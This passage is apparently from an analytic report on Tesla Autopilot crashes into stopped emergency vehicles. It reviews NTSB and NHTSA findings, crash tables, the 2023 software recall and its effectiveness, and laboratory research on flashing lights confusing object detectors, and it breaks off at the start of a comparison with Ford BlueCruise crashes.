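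The NTSB probably contributed to this split. In the brief, the design clause comes between two statements about the driver. The Observer and ISHN both printed a summary that uses a different order, and their wording is nearly identical, so it presumably came from the agency's announcement. The summary begins with the driver's inattention, overreliance and misuse, then adds that these were "coupled with" a system that permitted disengagement. An editor working from it would naturally lead with the driver.

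Some of the stories also got facts wrong. The Hill and Insurance Journal treated the last 14 minutes of Autopilot driving as the entire trip, which lasted 66 minutes. The Associated Press put the fire truck on the northbound side of the freeway.

### The legal status of the finding

The NTSB does not assign fault, so phrases like "at fault" and "to blame" are misleading for any of its findings. At the end of the brief, it cites federal regulations (section 831.4 of Title 49) that describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no formal issues and no adverse parties", which are not conducted to determine anyone's rights or liabilities. No court had tested the driver's account, the witness's statement or Tesla's logs.

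Section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the United States Code keeps every part of an NTSB report out of damages suits. In a suit against Tesla over this crash, neither side could show a jury the report's sentences about Autopilot's design or the driver. Each side would have to prove its case with its own witnesses and records.

NHTSA, which could have sought a recall, did not immediately comment on the brief. Iaconangelo wrote that officials there and at the Department of Transportation considered their existing authority enough to cover advanced driving features, although safety advocates wanted more rules.

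The NTSB made no new recommendations in the 2019 brief. It only quoted recommendation H-17-42 again, which Tesla still had not answered. At the time, the agency was still investigating two fatal crashes with Autopilot engaged, in Mountain View in March 2018 and in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Its 2026 recommendations after the two Ford crashes covered not only driver monitoring and performance standards but also crash-data recording, automatic crash notification and changes to Ford's system to reduce speeding.

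## 2018 to 2022: other crashes at emergency scenes and the federal investigation

NHTSA opened a formal defect investigation into Autopilot on 13 August 2021, almost two years after the NTSB published its brief. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), the NHTSA document that opened the investigation, lists eleven crashes, starting with Culver City in January 2018, in which a Tesla hit at least one vehicle at a scene where police, fire or other emergency vehicles had stopped to work. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one.

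### How the list grew

The investigation, PE21-020, covered an estimated 765,000 cars, almost all that Tesla had sold in the United States since the start of the 2014 model year (Krisher, 2021, *Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles*). NHTSA had confirmed that either Autopilot or TACC was on as each of the eleven cars approached the scene. Most of the crashes happened after dark, and the scenes had flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board.

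Similar crashes involving different drivers in nine states are harder to blame on the drivers than a single crash into a fire truck. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said the crashes illustrated key concerns about Tesla's system, which he thought made drivers complacent and failed in some unusual circumstances. Smith, quoted in KSL's *US opens probe into Tesla's Autopilot over emergency vehicle crashes*, also thought NHTSA had been "far too deferential and timid" toward Tesla. Before the agency could demand a recall, it had to upgrade this preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, and KSL reported that the two steps often take a year or more.

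The list soon changed. In a letter to Tesla on 31 August, NHTSA (2021) added a crash in Orlando, Florida, that had happened three days earlier. When the agency upgraded the investigation in June 2022, it had added six crashes in all and removed one, leaving sixteen. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the document announcing the upgrade, names them:

| Year | Crashes in the June 2022 analysis |
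|---|---|
| 2018 | Culver City, California |
| 2019 | Norwalk, Connecticut; Cloverdale, Indiana |
| 2020 | West Bridgewater, Massachusetts; Cochise County, Arizona; Charlotte, North Carolina; El Paso or Houston, Texas |
| 2021 | Mount Pleasant, South Carolina; Montgomery County, Texas; Lansing, Michigan; Belmont, California; Miami, Florida; San Diego, California; Orlando, Florida; Petaluma, California |
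| January 2022 | Desert Center, California |

(NHTSA places one of the Texas crashes in El Paso in its text and in Houston in its list. The injury count also fell from 17 to 15 although the list had grown, which the agency does not explain.)

The crash that NHTSA removed from its set of emergency-scene crashes happened in Laguna Beach, California, on 29 May 2018. A Tesla on Autopilot hit an empty police car, and the Tesla's driver had minor injuries (Gajanan, 2018, *Tesla in Autopilot Mode Crashes Into Parked Police Car in California*). On further review, NHTSA found that the police car had been parked out of traffic with no lights on, so the crash involved an emergency vehicle but no emergency scene. The agency kept it in a broader set of Autopilot crashes that it was also reviewing.

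The same month, a Tesla ran into the back of a fire truck at high speed in South Jordan, Utah, but NHTSA left the crash off its list. IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* quotes a police statement that the driver broke her ankle and admitted looking at her phone. She later sued Tesla, saying she had tried to brake but the brakes did not engage, according to FenderBender's *Driver Sues Tesla, Service King Over Utah Autopilot Crash*. The truck had reportedly stopped at a red light, which would explain the omission.

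Three of the six added crashes, in Texas (El Paso or Houston), Mount Pleasant and Belmont, happened before August 2021, which is better evidence that the first list was incomplete. NHTSA learned of the Texas crash only in March 2022, through a June 2021 order requiring manufacturers to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems. The Mount Pleasant crash did not involve an emergency vehicle. The Tesla hit a crash attenuator truck, which carries a large cushion on its back to protect road workers.

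### Norwalk, Cloverdale and Montgomery County

The Norwalk crash happened early on a Saturday in December 2019. Police on Interstate 95 had stopped behind a disabled car in the left-center lane, with their emergency lights on and flares behind them, according to Carscoops. A Model 3 hit one of the police cars and then the disabled car. Its driver told police that Autopilot was on and that he had been checking on his dog in the back seat. Claims Journal gives the date as 7 December, as NHTSA confirmed at the time. NHTSA's later list gives 10 December, which must be a mistake, because Police Magazine published *Tesla on "Autopilot" Slams Into Connecticut Patrol Vehicle Alongside Road* (2019) on the 9th.

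Three weeks later, on 29 December, a Model 3 hit a fire truck on Interstate 70 near Cloverdale, Indiana. The truck stood across the left lane with its lights flashing while its crew attended to an earlier crash, much as in Culver City. The crash killed the driver's 23-year-old wife and badly hurt the driver, who was 25. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Probing Fatal Crash of Tesla, Fire Truck in Indiana* reported that state police had ruled out alcohol and drugs. *Tesla Model 3 Driver Sues in Death of Wife in Indiana Crash* puts the time at about 8:11 a.m., close to sunrise there in late December.

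The driver told police that he often used Autopilot but could not remember whether it had been on. NHTSA confirmed that Autopilot or TACC was on in every listed crash, including this one, but that does not establish which of the two he was using. Claims Journal reported that he alleged in his lawsuit that the car was on Autopilot, and that he accused Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, of deceiving the public about what the system could do. The Culver City driver had made no such complaint.

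The crash in Montgomery County, Texas, on 27 February 2021 is the best documented of the three. The Wall Street Journal obtained dashcam footage and part of the car's log, and described them in a video in August 2023. The driver of a 2019 Model X set off just before 12:30 a.m. and switched on Autopilot about four minutes later, at 64 mph. Police reported that he was intoxicated. About 45 minutes into the drive, the car passed several emergency vehicles at the side of the highway and, at 54 mph, hit a police SUV stopped in its lane. The crash injured five officers and sent the man they had pulled over to the hospital.

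During the drive, the Model X alerted the driver 150 times to put his hands on the wheel, and he complied every time. Kothari (2023), in *Watch Tesla Model X On Autopilot Crash*, suggests that his intoxication may explain why he needed so many reminders. If Autopilot stayed on throughout, an alert came every 16 seconds on average. The case shows that a driver can comply with very frequent reminders for most of an hour and still not respond to a police car in front of him, although it is weak evidence about how reminders affect sober drivers.

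According to the logs, the car recognized an obstacle 2.5 seconds and 37 yards before the crash. These figures don't agree, because a car at 54 mph covers 66 yards in 2.5 seconds. Full braking at 0.9 g would stop a car from 54 mph in about 36 yards, so it could have stopped easily from 66 yards away but only barely from 37. The Journal reported that Autopilot tried to slow the car and then disengaged.

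| Crash | Time | Blocking the lane | Driver | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culver City | 8:40 a.m., daylight | Fire truck | Probably distracted, though accounts differ | No injuries |
| Norwalk | Early morning | Police car and disabled car | Checking on his dog, by his own account | Tesla hit both cars |
| Cloverdale | About 8:11 a.m., near sunrise | Fire truck | No alcohol or drugs | Passenger killed, driver badly hurt |
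| Montgomery County | About 1:15 a.m. | Police SUV | Intoxicated | Five officers injured, one other person hospitalized |

In each crash, the car continued toward a stationary vehicle and its driver did nothing effective to avoid it, but the drivers' circumstances differed. One was drunk, another had turned his attention to the back seat, and a third, a doctor in a case KSL places in North Carolina, was watching a film on his phone.

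The Culver City crash also stands out because the lead vehicle moved aside at the last moment. The Journal's account of the Texas crash includes no such vehicle, though the car had tracked traffic ahead earlier in the drive. The closest match happened in Japan, so it is not on NHTSA's list. According to a lawsuit filed in California, a Model X in Kanagawa in April 2018 accelerated from 15 to 24 mph after the vehicle ahead changed lanes, then hit a van, motorcycles and pedestrians, killing a man. The Tesla's driver had fallen asleep.

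### The sixteen crashes and the Culver City log

All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road for which Tesla intended Autopilot, so a common form of misuse, using Autopilot on other kinds of road, does not explain them. The table compares NHTSA's findings in June 2022 with the record of the Culver City crash.

| | Culver City | NHTSA's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Time available to see the hazard | 3 to 4 seconds after the lead vehicle moved | 8 seconds on average, where video existed |
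| Forward collision warning | Half a second before impact | In most crashes, immediately before impact |
| AEB | Did not activate | Activated in about half |
| Autopilot | On at impact | Gave up control less than 1 second before impact, on average |
| Hands on the wheel | None detected for 3 minutes 41 seconds | Detected in all eleven crashes with further data |
| Driver's response | No braking or steering | No evasive action 2 to 5 seconds before impact, in the same eleven |

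A car traveling at 65 mph covers about 760 feet in eight seconds. A driver at that speed who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked fully on a dry road would need roughly 300 feet to stop. The eight-second average does not show how much the crashes varied, and an analyst watching a video afterward knows what to look for. Even so, most attentive drivers should have been able to slow down or change lanes with that much notice. The Culver City driver probably had less time, though he was also going much more slowly.

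Most of these drivers had been meeting the requirements of Tesla's system, as measured by the car. Only two of those for whom NHTSA had logs had received a hands-on-wheel alert in the last five minutes before the crash. Four of the eleven had received none since they last switched Autopilot on. The Montgomery County driver, who received 150 alerts, was evidently an exception.

Culver City is almost certainly not one of the eleven crashes, because the car there detected no torque in the last minutes. If NHTSA did include it, the agency was wrong to say that all the cars had registered hands on the wheel. Either way, the comparison weakens the NTSB's use of the missing torque as a sign of overreliance, because the eleven drivers whose cars registered their hands also failed to respond in time.

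Autopilot tended to stop controlling the car in the last second before these crashes. NHTSA's August 2021 letter defined a relevant crash as one in which the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, so Tesla could not leave these crashes out of its count for NHTSA's investigation. A handover that late is of little use to the driver, who has almost no time to take over.

NHTSA reviewed 191 other crashes, at emergency scenes and elsewhere, that involved Autopilot or related features. It set aside 85 because something else, such as another driver, had caused them or because there was too little information. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor seemed to be that the driver intervened ineffectively or not at all. In about a quarter, it seemed to be that the driver had used the feature in conditions the owner's manual warned about, such as rain, ice or ordinary roads.

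Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106 crashes, and in 37 of those the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second. This is limited evidence that the drivers were paying attention, because the count would include a driver who looked up in alarm and grabbed the wheel just before impact. The finding about the eleven crashes at emergency scenes is stronger, because few of those drivers had received alerts and none took evasive action in the seconds when it would have helped most.

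### Foreseeable misuse

The NTSB had listed the Culver City driver's misuse of Autopilot as part of the probable cause, along with the system's design. In June 2022, NHTSA wrote that a driver's misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the behavior is foreseeable from the system's design or operation. It thus rejected a defense that a manufacturer might raise, that a system is not defective if it fails only when people ignore the instructions.

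NHTSA argued that a Level 2 system depends on the driver's supervision to be safe, so its designer has to consider how people will actually behave when using it, including in unintended ways. A system whose design makes drivers less likely to supervise it could therefore be defective even if all its sensors and software worked as Tesla had specified. NHTSA seems to have applied a narrower idea of a defect in 2017, when it found no incidents in which Autopilot had failed to perform as designed.

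One objection to treating foreseeable misuse as evidence of a defect is that people misuse every car, for example by speeding or driving drunk, and this does not make every car defective. The Montgomery County driver might well have crashed without Autopilot, since police noted that he swerved in his lane several times. Tesla denied the officers' claims against it and blamed the driver.

NHTSA would have to answer that Level 2 systems are a special case, because a car that steers itself for long periods may well encourage its driver to look away, while an ordinary car does not encourage its driver to drink. In June 2022, NHTSA had not yet determined whether Autopilot had this effect, or how strongly, and gave that open question as a reason for upgrading its investigation. It planned to examine how far Autopilot might increase the risks of human behavior by "undermining the effectiveness of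 the driver's supervision".

The agency was also telling the public that no car on sale could drive itself and that every state's law holds the human driver responsible for operating the vehicle (Fortune, 2022). This is compatible with the defect argument, because state law can hold a driver responsible for a crash while federal law requires the manufacturer to fix a design that makes such crashes more likely.

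### The emergency-light update

In a letter dated 31 August 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla how its cars detected first-responder scenes, including flashing lights, flares, cones, reflective vests and vehicles parked at an angle in a "fend-off" position, as Engine 42 was in Culver City. The agency also asked how low light affected detection.

In late September, Tesla sent some of its cars a software update over the internet. With the update, Autopilot was designed to detect flashing emergency lights in low light, alert the driver and change the car's speed. The timing suggests that Tesla was responding to the investigation, though it had known about the problem for longer. According to KSL, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of autonomous driving technology, told a conference in February 2020 that one example of a new task for the system was recognizing when a parked police car's lights were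 flashing.

On 12 October, NHTSA asked why Tesla had not filed a recall. In a second letter, NHTSA (2021) explained that a manufacturer must notify the agency within five working days once it knows, or should know, of a safety defect. This requirement also applies when the manufacturer sends a repair over the air, if the update reduces a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Software companies issue updates routinely, but a recall puts the problem on the public record and gives the regulator a way to check the repair.

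The letter also asked for the following:

- A chronology of the events and internal studies behind the update, including field incidents that motivated it.
- The models that had received it, and the reasons some cars could not.
- Tesla's assessment of whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash on the list.
- Tesla's technical or legal grounds, if it did not intend to file a recall.

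The request about past crashes was awkward for Tesla. Saying that the update would have prevented some of them would have strengthened the case that the old software was defective, while saying that it would have changed nothing would have cast doubt on the value of the repair. Failing to answer the letter could bring penalties of up to $22,992 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $115 million.

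Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall* reported that Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said NHTSA clearly wanted a recall. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021) covered the same dispute. The legal duty to issue a recall depends on whether the software had a safety defect, though, and Tesla could argue that it had only improved a working product. If every improvement counted as an admission of a defect, manufacturers would have a reason to delay improvements. But owners of older cars that could not take the update had a strong interest in knowing about the problem.

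The Desert Center crash happened in January 2022, more than three months after Tesla began sending out the update, although it is unclear whether that car had received it. The update probably would not have helped in Culver City, because it was meant for low light and that crash happened in daylight.

### Flashing lights and camera software

Later laboratory work gives some reason to think that flashing lights can mislead a camera-based system. In *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, the University of California, Irvine, and the Japanese company Fujitsu tested object detectors. These are programs that find objects in an image and give each a confidence score between 0 and 1. A driving system normally ignores detections that score below a set threshold.

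The researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic with red and blue emergency lights. The lights were off for the first 15 seconds, and the detectors recognized the car with a stable confidence above 0.9. The lights were on for the next 15 seconds, and the confidence of three detectors fluctuated, at times falling below 0.4. One detector recognized the Civic with a confidence of 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

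The researchers measured one set of lights with an optical sensor and found a flashing pattern that repeated about 1.3 times per second. The detectors' confidence rose and fell at the same rate, which is good evidence that the flashes caused the changes. Adding tracking software, which follows an object from frame to frame, did not help fill the gaps in detection.

The size of the effect depended on the lights. One detector still found the car with a confidence of 0.9 in about 90% of frames with blue lights, but about 20% of its scores were below 0.4 with red and blue lights. The researchers built software that removes the glare and combines the results with those of the original detector. It raised average confidence by 0.20 on two of the detectors and ran fast enough for use in a moving car.

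The test most relevant to Culver City varied the daylight. Feldman and colleagues filmed a Ford Fiesta with emergency lights from five meters away, ten times at 15-minute intervals as it got dark. One detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in complete darkness. When there was enough daylight, all four detectors' confidence stayed high even with the lights flashing. The Culver City crash happened at 8:40 in the morning, so the fire truck's lights are unlikely to explain why the Tesla detected the truck late.

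*PaniCar* says all sixteen crashes in the NHTSA investigation happened in the dark, but the Culver City crash did not, and the Cloverdale crash may not have. The mechanism might still be relevant, because the glare in these images is lens flare, which any bright light in or near the frame can cause, including the sun. The Culver City driver said he was facing the sun, but the researchers did not test sunlight in this way.

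A larger uncertainty is that the researchers had no access to Tesla's own detector. They tested widely used open-source programs and warned that the real causes of the crashes might differ. The headline of Hope's (2024) article on an earlier version of the research, *Self-Driving Cars Confused by Flashing Emergency Lights, Study Finds*, therefore goes further than the experiments. NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing lights. Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment were outside the scope of its program for reporting security flaws. That did not answer the main concern, because the flashing lights of an ordinary police car are not an adversarial change.

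Other evidence for the explanation is suggestive. The Wall Street Journal showed the Montgomery County footage to experts, who thought the flashing lights had created a hazy image that the software did not recognize as a stopped vehicle. It also obtained eight of the crash reports and found that emergency lights were flashing in at least six cases. But lights flash at nearly every emergency scene, so they would be present in many of these crashes even if they had no effect. The Laguna Beach car hit a parked police car that had no lights on, and these systems were known to have trouble with ordinary stationary vehicles too. Flashing lights may have worsened this weakness at night.

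### Did Autopilot make such crashes more likely?

The number of listed crashes doubled each year, from one in 2018 to eight in 2021. This growth could have occurred without any change in the risk per mile, because Tesla was selling many more cars, NHTSA's reporting order took effect in 2021, and the agency was by then looking for crashes of this kind.

People without driver assistance also hit emergency vehicles. Every state requires drivers to move over or slow down for stopped emergency vehicles, and fire crews park their trucks at an angle because they expect that some drivers won't. Showing that Autopilot raised the risk would require knowing how often Teslas passed such scenes with Autopilot on, and how often comparable drivers hit something when passing them under manual control. NHTSA's list has neither figure. The agency selected crashes that involved both a Tesla on Autopilot or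 TACC and an emergency scene, so the list can't be used to estimate how common such crashes are among other cars.

Data on crash types are also inconclusive. In a presentation, NHTSA (2026) compared several collections of crash data but warned that they are not directly comparable. Cars striking another vehicle from behind made up 18.2% of crashes in the reports that manufacturers file on driver-assistance systems, 11.1% in a national sample of police-reported crashes, and 40.8% in a study that observed Level 2 cars in everyday use.

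Rear-end collisions could be expected to make up a larger share of crashes involving Level 2 systems even if the systems did not raise the rate of those collisions. Drivers use the systems mostly on highways, where there are few intersections and cars often follow one another. A system that keeps cars in their lanes would also reduce other kinds of crash, so rear-end collisions would make up more of the remainder.

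Tesla's own figures, however, favored Autopilot, and Musk wrote in April 2021 that a Tesla using it was approaching a tenth of the average vehicle's chance of an accident. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which the agency published when it closed the investigation, gives several reasons to distrust such figures. A Tesla can report a crash only if it has a cellular connection and its antenna survives. Tesla also receives data mostly for crashes that set off air bags, seat-belt tensioners or similar devices, and only 18% of police-reported crashes set off an air bag.

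If Tesla counted only crashes in which air bags deployed and compared them with all police-reported crashes, its cars would look more than five times safer even if they were no safer. Comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot in use would avoid some of this problem, because the same limits on reporting apply to both, but the comparison would still have to account for differences in the roads they were driven on.

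Because of these gaps, counting reports could also make Autopilot look worse than a rival system with the same crash rate. Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned learned of crashes mainly when customers filed claims, so Tesla's wireless reporting may have brought more of its crashes to the agency's attention. NHTSA wrote that, for this reason, it had not relied on a simple comparison of rates. It looked instead at how long each hazard had been visible, how the car and driver had responded, and whether an attentive driver could reasonably have avoided the crash.

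## 2023 to 2026: the recall and the crashes since

At about 4 a.m. on 18 February 2023, emergency crews were dealing with a collision on Interstate 680 in Walnut Creek, California. A ladder truck stood diagonally across the freeway to block traffic, and other emergency vehicles had their warning lights flashing. A 2014 Model S with Autopilot on drove into the truck. The crash killed the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, 31, and seriously injured his brother Caleb in the passenger seat, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*. It also injured four firefighters, according to *特斯拉司機涉酒駕 118公路撞上消防車* (2026) in the Chinese-language American newspaper 星島日報.

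The Walnut Creek crash resembles the one in Culver City more closely than most of those on NHTSA's 2022 list. Tesla did not fit newer Autopilot hardware until October 2016, so the two cars almost certainly had the same kind of camera and radar. Both hit a fire truck parked at an angle to protect a crew. But the Walnut Creek crash happened at night, and no account of it mentions a lead vehicle that moved aside at the last moment. Tesla had designed its September 2021 update to detect flashing lights in the dark, but it sent the update to only some of its cars, and it is unclear whether a 2014 model could use it.

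Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes before the Walnut Creek crash, and the car's data reportedly indicated that Mendoza generally kept contact with the steering wheel during that time. In Culver City, the last stretch of Autopilot driving was about as long, but the car detected torque on the wheel for only 6% of it. By the measure Tesla used, Mendoza was supervising the car and the Culver City driver mostly wasn't, but both crashed into parked fire trucks. Carscoops found no credible evidence that Mendoza was intoxicated.

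### The family's lawsuit

Mendoza's family sued Tesla in 2024, arguing that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misrepresented what it could do. Tesla asked the court to dismiss the misrepresentation claims, but federal judge Vince Chhabria let them continue and called the name "Autopilot" itself "plausibly misleading".

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim normally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they could support a case. Chhabria therefore did not find that the name had misled Mendoza. At trial, the family would still have had to prove that Mendoza had relied on the name or on something else Tesla had said, which is hard to do when the driver has died.

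Tesla settled with the family in September 2026, less than two months before the trial was due to start on 26 October. The terms are confidential. Because of the settlement, no jury will decide how to divide the blame between a driver who had kept his hands on the wheel and the company whose system counted this as supervision. The car's data will also not be examined publicly at a trial.

### NHTSA's closing analysis

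NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation on 25 April 2024. By then it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially said to have been in use. It examined 446 of them, from January 2018 to August 2022, in detail, using video, data recorders and logs where it could get them. For the other 510, from the following year, it relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions, with video and logs for some. NHTSA sorted the crashes as follows:

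| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost traction, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver's steering switched off Autosteer but left TACC on | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or unrelated to the crash | 81 | 7 |
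| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the first three types, which totaled 467 crashes. (Full Self-Driving is a separate Tesla system that does more of the driving but also needs constant supervision.) All 14 deaths among the 467 happened in frontal crashes, the group that includes the crashes at emergency scenes. One of these crashes killed two people. NHTSA also reports 49 injuries in the 211 frontal crashes, but its breakdown lists injuries only for the 143 it studied in detail, so the real number is probably higher.

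NHTSA learned of only 12 of the 467 crashes through owners' complaints, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the document that closed the investigation. It learned of most of them from the press or from the crash reports it had required manufacturers to file since 2021.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the impact:

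| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds (Culver City: 3 to 4 seconds) | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The Culver City crash belongs in the table's largest group, or perhaps in the row above if the driver could see part of the fire truck before the vehicle ahead moved aside. More than half of the drivers in the table had at least five seconds to see the obstacle, so a suddenly appearing obstacle is a poor explanation for most of these crashes.

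NHTSA argued that even drivers with less than two seconds to respond could have made the crash less severe. This is reasonable, but they would have had little time to brake. A driver at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react has at most half a second left to brake, enough to slow by about 10 mph on a dry road.

NHTSA could determine how the driver responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of them the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. Late responses are to be expected in crash data, because drivers who brake in time usually don't crash. People who run into stopped vehicles without any automation often brake late too, and NHTSA gave no comparable figures for them. The visibility times are better evidence because they show that many of the drivers who crashed had time to avoid it, though not how often Autopilot drivers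 miss a hazard.

The frontal crashes also happened away from emergency scenes. In March 2023 a Model Y traveling at highway speed hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. That July, another Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path in Warrenton, Virginia, in a fatal crash similar to the one in Williston seven years earlier. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and child, and the truck, in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It found crashes with late or no evasive action on every generation of Tesla's hardware, not only on older cars like the one in Culver City.

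### The "critical safety gap"

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems, using answers to its questions and its own vehicle tests. It called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that was easy to switch on and had few limits on where and how it could run.

When a driver turned the wheel to adjust the car's course, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer, paused lane centering, and then resumed it automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The Culver City driver had described the same problem to the NTSB in 2018.

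The design also posed a more direct danger. In the 111 crashes where the driver's steering had switched off Autosteer, TACC stayed on, so the car held its speed while nobody was steering. NHTSA studied 55 of these in detail, and in 43 the crash came less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer. Many of these drivers may not have known they had overridden it.

NHTSA also wrote that other companies tended to name their systems with words such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which suggest that the driver and the car work together, while "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control. Christopher Hart had made a similar objection in his 2017 statement on the Williston crash.

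NHTSA concluded that the mismatch had created "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. It counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse apparently played a role. After reviewing hundreds of crashes, NHTSA had in effect adopted the view of Autopilot's design that the NTSB took in 2019 after investigating one.

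Mistaken expectations of Autopilot only partly explain the Culver City crash, though, because the driver knew some of the system's limits and relied on it anyway. A system that detected when he stopped supervising would probably have helped him more than a clearer name or a better explanation.

The comparison with other makers is also hard to check, because NHTSA did not name the systems or publish scores for them with its conclusion. But anyone with the cars could test the agency's claim about steering.

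### The recall of December 2023

NHTSA began presenting its findings to Tesla on 16 October 2023. On 12 December, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered 2,031,220 cars, every model it had built with any version of Autopilot. In the filing, Tesla described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Its remedy for the defect was a software change, like the emergency-light update it had sent out two years earlier without a recall.

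NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a later letter to Tesla, lists the five changes. The last column of this table gives an assessment of how each would have affected the driver in Culver City.

| Change | Effect | Bearing on the Culver City driver |
|---|---|---|
| Option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk | Overriding the steering switches off both Autosteer and TACC, and the car slows noticeably | Little. He had overridden Autosteer on other occasions, but not before the crash |
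| Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and similar controls off the highway | More demands on drivers who use Autopilot on ordinary roads | None. He was on a freeway |
| Closer monitoring just after Autopilot starts | Catches drivers who stop supervising at once | Little. Autopilot had been on for almost 14 minutes |
| One-week suspension for repeated forced disengagements | Penalizes drivers who often ignore warnings or need many | Perhaps some, over months of use |
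| Larger warnings, higher on the central screen | Makes messages easier to notice, on the Model 3 and Model Y only | None. He had a Model S, and it displayed no warning in the last minutes |

The suspension is the only change that might have altered the Culver City driver's habits. A driver gets a strike when warnings escalate or come too often, and three strikes lead to a forced disengagement. The car suspends Autopilot for a week after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether it has a working cabin camera. If each disengagement takes three strikes, a suspension takes nine or fifteen strikes. The Culver City driver received four alerts on the morning of the crash, and only one escalated to a chime, so he might have received one strike under this system.

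The single-pull option removes the dangerous state in which TACC runs while nobody steers. But it also makes an accidental override more disruptive, which could have given the driver, who already held the wheel lightly to avoid overrides, more reason to keep a light grip.

All five changes concern the driver, as the NTSB's probable cause did in 2019, and none helps the car recognize a stopped fire truck. This is consistent with the recall's definition of the defect as insufficient control over misuse, but a car with the recall installed depends on its driver at least as much as before.

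Tesla could deliver the changes over the air, so most cars had them quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 cars (90%) as repaired at the end of March 2024 and 2,007,492 (98.8%) at the end of 2025, which left about 24,000 unrepaired. This is an excellent rate, because most mechanical recalls require owners to bring their cars in, and many never do. But a car counts as repaired once it has the software, even if its owner has never turned on the single-pull option.

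### Did the recall work?

On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, to find out whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which announced the query, cites crashes involving repaired cars and the results of early tests.

There were 20 such crashes with the new software installed, including all three types from the investigation: nine were frontal, six involved a loss of traction, and five happened after the driver had overridden the steering. The reports recorded no injuries.

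Twenty crashes alone are weak evidence that the recall failed, because no one expected it to prevent all of them. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after Tesla filed the recall averaged fewer than five a month. This difference doesn't establish a large improvement, because cars received the update gradually, crash reports take time to arrive and be checked, and NHTSA called its count preliminary.

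Engineers at NHTSA's test center found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began if the cabin camera was covered. The camera is the part of the system that can detect a driver looking away, and a driver can cover it. The Culver City car had no cabin camera. Cars of that generation may well behave like a newer car with its camera covered, in which case the new software would not have warned their drivers any earlier. NHTSA did not test this directly, and the result does not apply to cars whose cameras can see the driver.

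NHTSA had other complaints about the remedy:

- Cars already on the road did not get the single-pull option as their default setting. An owner had to find it in a menu and could switch it off again, even while driving.
- After sending out the recall, Tesla changed how sensitive the new checks were just after Autopilot starts, and how long they lasted.
- Tesla released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and collisions in high-speed turn lanes, without making them part of the recall.

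The separate updates revived the 2021 dispute over when a software improvement counts as repairing a defect. NHTSA again asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall for them.

In its letter of 6 May 2024, the agency asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy, the number of hands-on-wheel warnings, and every strike and suspension for each car. It also asked whether Tesla had ever estimated how many crashes the single-pull option would prevent. Comparing crashes per mile in cars with and without the update would be a much better test of the recall than the count of 20 crashes, although owners who install updates late may also drive differently.

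As of late 2026, it is unclear whether NHTSA has reached a conclusion in its recall query. In September 2026, 星島日報 described NHTSA as still studying Tesla crashes into stopped emergency vehicles, but that description matches the investigation opened in 2021 and closed in 2024, so it is poor evidence that the recall query remains open.

### Two Fords on BlueCruise

The problem with stationary vehicles extends beyond Tesla. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles eight days apart, killing three people in total. Neither crash involved an emergency scene. The NTSB's final report on both crashes, published on 31 March 2026, is far more detailed than its brief on Culver City.

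| | Culver City, 2018 | San Antonio, February 2024 | Philadelphia, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
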